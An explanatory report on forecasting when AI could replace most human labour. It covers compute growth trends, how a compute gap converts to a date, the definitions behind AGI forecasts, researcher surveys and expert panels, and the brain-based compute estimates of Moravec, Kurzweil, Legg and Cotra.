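# Forecasting when AI could replace most human labour, and how far the date depends on computing trends

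## The forecast and the terms needed to follow it

Since the late 1990s, some computer scientists have forecast that if computing trends continue, usable general AI will arrive within a few years of 2025. "General" means able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, unlike a chess program, which handles one task. "Usable" means cheap enough to be worth running. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) expected cheap machines of the 2020s to have the necessary hardware. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg (2009), who soon afterwards co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave about 2025 as the most likely year.

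December 2026 lies inside that window. AI systems now solve open problems in mathematics but still can't do most jobs, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. The best models can do software and research tasks that take a skilled person a couple of hours, with 80% reliability, but most jobs consist of longer and messier work. So labour-replacing AI, which this report defines as AI able to do most paid human work at least as well as people and at a competitive cost, doesn't exist yet.

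### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind the forecast is short:

1. Some amount of computing is enough for labour-replacing AI.
2. The computing available to AI developers grows at a roughly steady rate.
3. The available amount therefore reaches the required amount by a date that anyone can calculate.
4. Developers who have enough computing then produce the ability.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how most forecasts in this family work. A forecaster picks an anchor, typically an estimate of the human brain's computing capacity, and projects when available computing will match it.

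Each step can be wrong even if the others are right. The requirement may be wrong, since estimates of the brain's capacity differ by a factor of ten or more depending on what researchers measure. Growth may slow because factories can't make enough chips, or because investors stop paying for them. The calculated date may be for a national supercomputer, which can reach the required amount decades before a machine that an employer could afford to run in place of a clerk. And developers may have all the computing they need without knowing what program to run on it. Sarma and colleagues write that the step from brain-equivalent computing to general AI is "assumed rather than demonstrated". Legg already thought in 2009 that finding the right algorithms had become the main question.

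If a forecaster thinks the estimates of the requirement, the growth rate and the final step from computing to ability each have an 80% chance of being right, and treats the three as independent, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%. An error could also bring the date forward, for example if the true requirement is a hundred times lower than the estimate.

### Counting calculations

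Compute is the total number of calculations used to build or run an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

The size of a training run is a total, measured in FLOP, while the power of a chip or supercomputer is a speed, measured in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse, and older writing often abbreviates FLOP per second to "FLOPS". A machine that performs 10^18 FLOP per second for 10^7 seconds, a little under four months, completes 10^25 FLOP. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives that total for Inflection-2, the largest model with a publicly reported compute budget in 2023.

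An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a rise from 1,000 to 100,000 is two orders of magnitude. The same interim report puts the average for notable models of 2010 at about 10^15 FLOP, ten orders of magnitude below Inflection-2. Comparing an average with a leading model somewhat overstates the growth among comparable models, but any reasonable correction would remove only a small part of the ten-billion-fold difference.

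Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor over each equal period of time, as in 1, 2, 4, 8. The doubling time is the time the quantity takes to double. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a research institute's dashboard tracking such trends, estimates that training compute for leading language models grows by a factor of five each year, equivalent to doubling every 5.2 months or gaining 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

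Training compute is all the calculations used to train one model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs are good. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to do work, such as answering a customer's email. A developer pays for training once per model and for inference every time anyone uses it. Forecasters have to specify which of the two they mean, because training compute mostly affects when a system can first exist, while inference compute mostly affects what each hour of its work costs. The distinction has become less sharp since 2024, because developers can now get some added ability by using more inference compute. 80,000 Hours notes that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 model on coding problems kept rising when OpenAI let it think for up to 100 times longer than normal. A third category, experiment compute, is used to test research ideas, for instance by trying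 out a new training method on fifty small models before anyone trains a large one.

### From a gap to a date

The third step of the argument is arithmetic:

years to wait = log(compute needed / compute now) / log(growth factor per year)

If compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years it has grown by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. Setting this equal to the gap, which is the ratio of the compute required to what developers have now, and taking logarithms gives *t* = log(gap) / log(*g*), in any base. If the requirement is a thousand times what developers have now and compute grows tenfold a year, the wait is log(1,000) / log(10), or three years. At fivefold growth, it is 4.3 years.

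The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the gap between available and required compute, so a large error in the requirement shifts the date less than one might expect. Setting the requirement ten times too low makes the forecast one year too early if compute grows tenfold a year, but nearly seven years too early if compute doubles only every two years.

The formula also works only if the growth factor is constant. If growth varies from year to year, the forecaster multiplies the yearly factors until their product reaches the size of the gap. For example, yearly growth factors of 10, 5, 5 and 4 close a thousandfold gap in four years.

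### What "computing trends" has meant

Forecasters have used the phrase for at least three different things, which grow at very different speeds.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny switches that do a chip's work. At that pace, new chips would go from one billion transistors to 32 billion in ten years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes the law in terms of computing power, which doubled on chips about every two years over five decades. Both versions describe a single chip and don't cover chip prices or how many chips people buy.

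Price-performance is how much compute a dollar buys. If $1,000 pays for twice as many calculations this year as last year, price-performance has doubled. This trend mattered to Moravec, who argued (quoted in Grace 2015) that human-like machines would make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, with "brains" at about $1,000. Nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. For a $10 million machine to become a $1,000 machine, price-performance has to rise ten-thousandfold. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance for AI chips has recently grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. At that rate, by the waiting-time formula, Moravec's condition would add 23 years.

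The remaining meaning is growth in spending. A company that buys ten times as many chips has ten times the compute even if no chip has improved. Higher spending accounts for most of the growth in training compute since 2010, and better hardware for a smaller share, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025). Training costs have recently grown about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in hardware gives 5.2, close to the measured fivefold growth in training compute.

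The thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years at the pace of Moore's law, 17 years at the recent pace of improvement in price-performance, and a little over four years at the recent pace of growth in training compute. The condition "if computing trends continue" is therefore incomplete until the forecaster names the trend. The choice of trend also affects whether the condition has held. Someone who in 1998 expected only chips to improve would have badly underestimated the training runs of the 2020s, because companies also spent much more on them.

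### Better methods, and what compute buys

AI progress depends on algorithmic progress as well as hardware and money. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same ability with less compute. OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than its earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The speed of this progress is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites published estimates of the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given ability that range from threefold to sixtyfold.

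Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a chosen base year. It gives forecasters one quantity to track, which is why *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses it as the key input to AI development. In a worked example from 80,000 Hours, developers use four times as much training compute each year and algorithmic progress makes each unit three times as effective, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. A thousandfold increase in effective compute would take five years from the extra training compute alone and 2.8 years with both.

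If the growth factor includes algorithmic progress, the requirement has to stay fixed at what the base year's methods would need. A forecaster who also lowers the requirement each year because methods are improving counts the same progress twice.

Multiplying the two factors also suggests that they are independent, and they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale, so some of the apparent progress from new ideas may be a result of bigger training runs. If that is right, a fall in spending would slow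 both factors, and a forecaster can't lower one in the twelvefold figure while holding the other fixed. For example, if growth in training compute dropped from fourfold to twofold a year and algorithmic progress stayed at threefold, effective compute would still grow sixfold. If algorithmic progress depends on scale, effective compute would grow more slowly than that.

Scaling laws link all this compute to ability. A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and its compute, size and data. Typically the error follows a power law, so each doubling of an input cuts the error by the same fraction. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the error by 10%, a thousandfold increase would lower it by about 27%. These relationships have held across many orders of magnitude, and they are the best reason to think that more compute will keep producing better models.

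They are much weaker support for a date. A language model's prediction error measures how badly it guesses the next piece of text, and no one has a formula for predicting from this number whether the model could run a payroll department. Sarma and colleagues say the relationship between such measurable quantities and general intelligence is unclear. Specific abilities can also appear abruptly while the error falls smoothly. For example, models improved sharply at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

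### Reading the date in a forecast

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, so "around 2025" could refer to the mode, the median, another percentile or the mean. The mode is the single most likely year. The median, or 50th percentile, is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Other percentiles work the same way, so if the 10th percentile is 2020, the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event happens by 2020. The mean, or expected value, is the average of the years, weighted by their probabilities.

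For AI, the mode, median and mean usually differ, because the event could come much later than the most likely year but only a little earlier. The long tail of late dates pulls the mean, and usually the median, past the mode. Legg's forecast had its mode at about 2025, its mean at 2028, and 90% of its probability between 2018 and 2036. Reading it as "AI by 2025" makes it seem much bolder than it was, and the absence of labour-replacing AI in December 2026 doesn't refute it.

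Each year that passes without the event is still evidence about when it will happen. Suppose a forecaster gave a 40% chance that the event would happen by the end of 2026, and it doesn't. If nothing else has changed the forecaster's mind, the remaining 60% scales up to 100%. The new median is then the year by which the old forecast had reached 70%, which is the original 40% plus half of the remaining 60%.

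## Choosing the event to forecast

Forecasters' median dates are comparable only if they refer to the same event, and often they don't. Many forecasters predict "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) without saying what would count. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" without defining it. The blogger Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this makes the prediction hard to grade when the year is over.

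The choice of event can change the forecast date more than any plausible assumption about compute. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and even odds that they could take over every occupation by 2116. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, a forecaster would have to misjudge the compute requirement by about 48 orders of magnitude to produce the same 69-year difference.

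### The rival events

Shane Legg places several AI milestones on one scale, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thinking, including rare achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. Artificial superintelligence lies beyond that. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later, so his date for "AGI" could be 2028 or as late as 2034, depending on which level is meant. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts predict superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, before Legg's median date for minimal AGI.

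Two other events come from surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines high-level machine intelligence as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

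Automation of all remote work is a narrower event, because it covers only work an employee could do through a computer. Forecasters often relax it further. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) collects the dates of well-known forecasters, but it defines the event as the automation of "most purely cognitive labor", not all of it. FutureSearch admits that even this shared definition is a bit of a stretch for some of those forecasters.

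The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely given up the term AGI in favour of more precise milestones. In their December 2025 model, AI Futures (2025) define these three among others:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a company that is trying to build AGI. With this AI and no human coders, the company's project would have to go as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. The AI may use 5% of the project's compute.
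- A Superhuman AI Researcher can automate all AI research. It has to qualify as an Automated Coder and, on a further 1% of the compute, choose and interpret experiments as well as a staff on which everyone is as good as the best researcher.
- Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It needn't do all of them at once, but it must manage any 10% of them on half of the country's AI compute.

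An Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher could exist before AI can do most office jobs, since neither needs any skill outside AI development. They matter for labour-replacing AI because they might speed up later AI progress.

Some definitions don't mention jobs. Sarma and colleagues, in their catalogue for RAND, include one that scores AI on tests adapted from human psychology. GPT-4 reached 27% of the level of a well-educated adult on these tests, and GPT-5 reached 57%. They also list transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Whether that happens depends on how people use AI as well as on its capabilities.

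### What AI researchers believed in 2023

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. The respondents were 15% of the people they contacted, and they found no sign that non-response had distorted the results much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive.

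Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. They had 1,714 respondents for high-level machine intelligence and 774 for full automation of labour.

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey | 50% date in the 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
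| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

The median dates changed a great deal between surveys. In the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation had moved 28 years later, although AI improved considerably in that period.

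The forecasts also depended on how the question was worded. Half of the respondents gave the probability that the event would happen within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the years by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities, even though both forms measure the same belief. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

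### Why the answers were 69 years apart

If jobs consist of tasks, a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet respondents to the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and to each later survey put full automation more than sixty years after high-level machine intelligence. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi found this result bizarre, since AI would be doing AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while other jobs remained out of its reach.

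Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but there are some possible causes in the questionnaire. One is that only the question on high-level machine intelligence included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. This difference probably explains little, because it could move the median by decades only if respondents thought a very long disruption was quite likely.

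The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation of labour, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is likely to give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of tasks in general. Of the occupations respondents wrote in, 91 were in computing and mathematics, the largest group, and 56 were in healthcare.

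Respondents may also have read the questions differently. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest that people may have included physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Or respondents may have estimated when AI would be adopted in all occupations, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, even though they worked from the published paper.

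Averaging can then turn a modest difference of opinion into a large difference in the median. Suppose six of ten respondents are certain that the event will come by 2050, and the other four are certain that it won't come before 2150. The average curve is at 60% in 2050, so the pooled median is 2050 or earlier. If a change of wording moves two people into the late group, the curve is at only 40% in 2050, and the median moves to 2150 or later. Real answers are less extreme, but the survey fits this pattern, since the 10% dates for the two events are only ten years apart. Adamczewski (2024) also explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting a curve to each response and combining the curves both require judgement.

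The 69-year gap is therefore little evidence of how long AI would take to get from all tasks to all jobs. It mostly reflects how unsettled the researchers' views were. Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how far their own fields had come towards human-level performance since they entered them, and extrapolated from the answers. The median projection was 19 years, which favours the earlier date because it is close to the 24-year wait for high-level machine intelligence and far from the 93-year wait for full automation of labour.

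### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

A newer source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition allowed the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

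The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median, on the same assumption, was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' overall median to roughly 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%).

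Compared with high-level machine intelligence, this event leaves out physical work, ignores a tenth of the tasks and allows a much higher cost. The panel also answered two and a half years after the 2023 survey, following a lot of progress, yet its date is no earlier than that survey's 2047. The 90th-percentile standard may explain some of this, but who answers clearly matters too. AI Futures' *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a 2025 survey of people who had signed up to forecast AI progress, the median date for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030. That survey called the event "human-level machine intelligence" and shortened it to HLMI, the same abbreviation Grace and colleagues use for high-level machine intelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants, with some simplification, as junior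 AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude in their review that definitions explain much of the apparent disagreement about dates, but that people with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data still disagree. Definitions also affect what people do with a forecast. In wargames in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they expected.

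The expert panel may be too cautious. In an earlier round, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that experts have generally underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. However, their errors on test scores don't show how far off the same experts are about whole occupations.

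### Three hard cases

Definitions that sound alike give different results in edge cases. The table shows whether each event would have happened if an AI system's only shortcoming were the one named at the top of the column.

| Event | It can't fix a sink | It costs ten times the wage | It does every task but nobody trusts it with the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High-level machine intelligence | No | No | Yes |
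| Full automation of labour | No | No | Yes |
| The expert panel's AGI | Yes | No | Yes, if most panellists agree |
| TED-AI | Yes | Yes, within its compute limit | Yes |

Proving famous theorems isn't enough for an AI to meet any of these definitions, because they all require breadth. If the AI can also do every kind of desk work but can't fix a sink, it meets only the definitions that leave out physical work. Researchers in 2023 expected AI to be able to wire a new house before it could do difficult mathematics. They put wiring a house 17 years away, proving theorems worthy of top journals 22 years away, and solving long-standing open problems in mathematics 27 years away. AI was solving such problems by 2026. A forecaster who treated difficult mathematics as a sign that AI could do everything else would have concluded much too soon that it could.

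An AI that does a job at ten times the wage fails Moravec's condition that it cost less than a person, but its cost could soon fall to match the wage. This would take just under six years if computing price-performance rises 1.49-fold a year, or about a year and a half if better methods also cut the compute needed per task threefold a year. But market prices may fall more slowly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Clark quotes, argues that if a human-level software engineer could run on a single H100, a common AI chip, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, 15 times the price when he was writing. By this argument, competition for chips would push the price of AI labour up towards the wage, even if the chips cost far less to make and run.

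Trust is harder to separate from ability. Suppose an AI can do everything a pharmacist does, but the law still requires a human signature. The AI can do the job under any of the definitions in the table, and the law only delays its use. But if pharmacies refuse the AI because it occasionally gives a lethal dose, it can't yet do the job as well as a person. The two situations may look the same from outside, because an AI that nobody uses for the job never builds up a record of errors.

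### A checklist for a usable definition

A forecaster can prevent most of these confusions by answering six questions in advance.

- Does the threshold count tasks or jobs, and what share of them? Respondents to a 2018 survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, expected AI to be capable of 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years but 99% only in 50. Counting jobs is stricter. If every job had ten tasks and AI could do a random 90% of all tasks, it could do the whole of only 35% of jobs. At 99% of tasks it could do 90% of jobs.
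- Is physical work in or out? If it is in, the date also depends on progress in robotics, which a forecast based only on training compute doesn't capture.
- What is the cost ceiling? It should be a multiple of the wage, and the forecaster should say whether the cost is the market price or the expense of running the system.
- How reliable must the AI be? An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time, if the errors are independent. For paid work, the natural standard is the error rate of the people who do it now.
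- Does the event consist in capability or in actual use? Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first existence of a capable system, its deployment in products and workflows, and measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.
- Who judges, and by what test? Legg proposes a broad set of cognitive tests, followed by months in which teams with full access to the system search for weaknesses. Prediction markets need criteria that anyone can verify, and Sarma and colleagues think this narrows the event and probably makes market dates earlier. The expert panel's majority vote avoids that problem, but panellists then forecast one another's opinions. After criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute reworded an earlier result for this reason, as a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025)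 records. What had read as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 became a forecast that 23% of panellists would say rapid progress best matched what had happened.

The definition of labour-replacing AI given at the start answers most of these questions. It includes physical work, so an AI without a body could qualify only if desk work made up more than half of all paid work. It counts an AI once it can do the work, even if employers are slow to use it. The definition leaves open whether "most" refers to tasks or jobs and who decides that the threshold has been reached, so anyone who forecasts a date should specify both.

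## Estimates from the brain's computing power, and why they pointed to the 2020s

After choosing an event, a forecaster has to estimate how much compute it requires. The oldest method starts from the human brain, the only thing known to have human abilities. If the brain performs a certain number of calculations per second, a computer of the same speed should have enough power to do what people do. Moravec, Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil all used versions of this method. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked instead how much compute developers would need to train such a machine, and got a date about 25 years later. (TAI is transformative AI.)

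### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robotics researchers had already written programs that did a similar job. The calculation has four steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
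3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

An instruction is a basic step such as adding two numbers, so it is roughly comparable to a FLOP.

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second is for reproducing the brain's behaviour, and simulating its cells would take more. With 100 billion neurons, the estimate allows 1,000 instructions per second for each. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumes very efficient programs that imitate the combined behaviour of groups of about a thousand neurons.

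The fourth step is the weakest. It scales by volume, which assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. By Moravec's figures the retina has 100 million neurons, so the brain, with about 100 billion, has only 1,000 times as many. Scaling by neurons would put the requirement at 10^12 instructions per second, a hundredth of the estimate by volume, and there's no obvious reason to prefer volume.

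Moravec used the chess computer Deep Blue to check the estimate for the brain. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary chess program needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so it did the work of a computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue narrowly beat in 1997, could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took the close match as support for the estimate. But nobody had measured that fraction. Brain estimates of 10^13 and 10^16 would have implied fractions of about a third and one in 3,000 respectively, and either would have been hard to rule out.

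### From the estimate to a date

Moravec's economic condition was a "brain" costing about $1,000. According to his *Rise of the Robots*, high-end desktop computers had reached 10^9 instructions per second by the late 1990s. Reaching the required 10^14 meant a 100,000-fold increase, or about 17 doublings. A cheap computer would reach that speed in about 2023 if each doubling took 18 months, or in about 2040 if each took 30 months.

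The table gives the year for other combinations, starting from 10^9 instructions per second in 1998.

| Required instructions per second | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 (scaling by neurons) | 2008 | 2013 | 2023 |
| 10^14 (scaling by volume) | 2015 | 2023 | 2040 |
| 10^16 (about Kurzweil's figure) | 2021 | 2033 | 2056 |

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its number of connections rather than its volume. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach this speed by about 2020, because he thought the growth of computing would keep accelerating. He also expected that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge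 conversing with it by text couldn't tell it from a person.

The dates in the table run from 2008 to 2056, so the method alone doesn't point to the 2020s. Kurzweil reached that decade by assuming a high computing requirement and very fast growth, and Moravec by assuming a lower requirement and slower growth. When Moravec was writing, computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months. At that pace his requirement would have been met in 2015, so a date in the 2020s allowed for some slowdown. Their agreement is weak evidence for the date, because their differences on both inputs happened to cancel and both assumed that $1,000 would keep buying exponentially more computing.

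Moravec gave separate dates for the hardware and for human-level AI. He expected home computers to have the necessary power before 2030, but thought machines would need until around 2050 to match people at everything. People who cite him as predicting human-level AI in the 2020s leave out the second date.

He also argued that AI's limited achievements over fifty years did not mean it was centuries away, as some people thought. They revealed little about what faster computers would bring, because researchers had worked for thirty years without better hardware. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful, but those used by AI researchers stayed at about a million instructions per second because tighter budgets pushed researchers towards cheaper machines. After 1990 their computing power doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise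 speech and steer vehicles across the country.

### Legg's case for 2025

Legg looked at the fastest supercomputers instead of cheap machines. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he predicted they would reach about 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. These speeds are far above most estimates for the brain, so Legg thought algorithms were now the main question.

More computing makes the right algorithms easier to find because researchers can test more candidate designs, and because the design they find doesn't have to be efficient. An algorithm that wastes 99% of its calculations would be too slow to be useful on a computer that only just matches the brain, but it would work on one a hundred times faster. There are presumably many more wasteful designs that work than efficient ones, so a faster computer leaves researchers with many more usable designs to find.

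Legg also drew on neuroscience. He thought researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards, and that the hard part was the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He expected neuroscience to help little with the cortex for at least five years. But he guessed that within ten years machine-learning researchers would have networks that could perform the same function by learning layered models of the world from data. Deep learning did develop roughly this way, though the study of the cortex contributed little to today's language models.

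Legg repeated his 2009 forecast unchanged at the end of 2010 and 2011. People sometimes quote its mean, 2028, as the median. In a 2011 interview, he did give 2028 as his 50% date, with a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050. But he also said his forecast followed a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. A log-normal curve that starts in 2011 and has his mode and mean puts the median at about 2027 and the 90% date at about 2036. The two versions nearly agree on the median but differ by more than a decade on the 90% date.

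Carl Shulman, commenting on the original post, questioned Legg's 90% probability for 2018 to 2036. Other people with similar expertise disagreed strongly, so Shulman thought Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg replied that very few people followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar dates. He admitted that his sample was probably biased, which leaves little support for such a narrow range.

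### Cotra's question: the compute to train a brain

A computer as fast as the brain still needs a program. Moravec expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to do the learning once and then copy the result into many robots. But he didn't include this learning in his estimate of the computing power required. In modern AI, learning takes more computing power than running the finished program, because a network has to process an enormous number of examples before it can do anything useful.

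Cotra wrote her report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020, and then when a developer could afford that much. Her main formula is:

training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

For the first term, Cotra assumed that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second and that a trained network would need ten times as much, because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The number of training examples depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a network. Cotra estimated that the network would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the number of connections in a human brain.

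The middle term is the horizon length, which is roughly how long a network has to act before there is feedback on how well it did. Feedback is almost immediate when a network predicts the next word, but might take years when it learns to run a company. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and split the range into short, medium and long horizons. She added three other ways to estimate the total, which gave her six "anchors".

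| Anchor | What it is based on | Median requirement (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after about half a minute | 10^31 |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after about nine hours | 3 × 10^34 |
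| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after about a year | 10^38 |
| Evolution | All computing by animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, which is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised it about a thousandfold, partly because AI systems learn much less from each example than people do. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She then removed the lowest values, because if they were right, some company would already have succeeded. The largest training run of 2019 used about 10^23 FLOP and cost only about $1 million, so a few times that amount was easily within reach. This raised the median to 10^28 FLOP.

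Cotra calculated the evolution anchor by multiplying 10^16 seconds of evolution by about 10^25 FLOP per second, the combined computing of all the animals alive at a typical moment. Most of that computing took place in tiny creatures such as nematode worms. She gave a 10% chance that even this anchor was too low.

To get a date, Cotra also projected three trends. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, and that better methods would halve the compute required for training every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. Once spending was doubling every two years, the three trends together would make effective compute grow about 2.4-fold a year. Her median date was about 2050.

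Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had set a lower threshold for what counts as transformative and come to think that training with quick feedback might be enough to produce it. AI had also improved faster than she expected.

### Which inputs were wrong

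Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviewed the forecast using a 2025 assessment by John Crox. Crox had compared the inputs of Tom Davidson's successor to Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, as training compute rose 3.6-fold and better methods made each unit three times as effective. Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson were fairly close on spending and the price of compute. They left out the growing length of training runs and badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which Cotra had put at only about 1.3-fold a year. All of these errors made the forecast too late.

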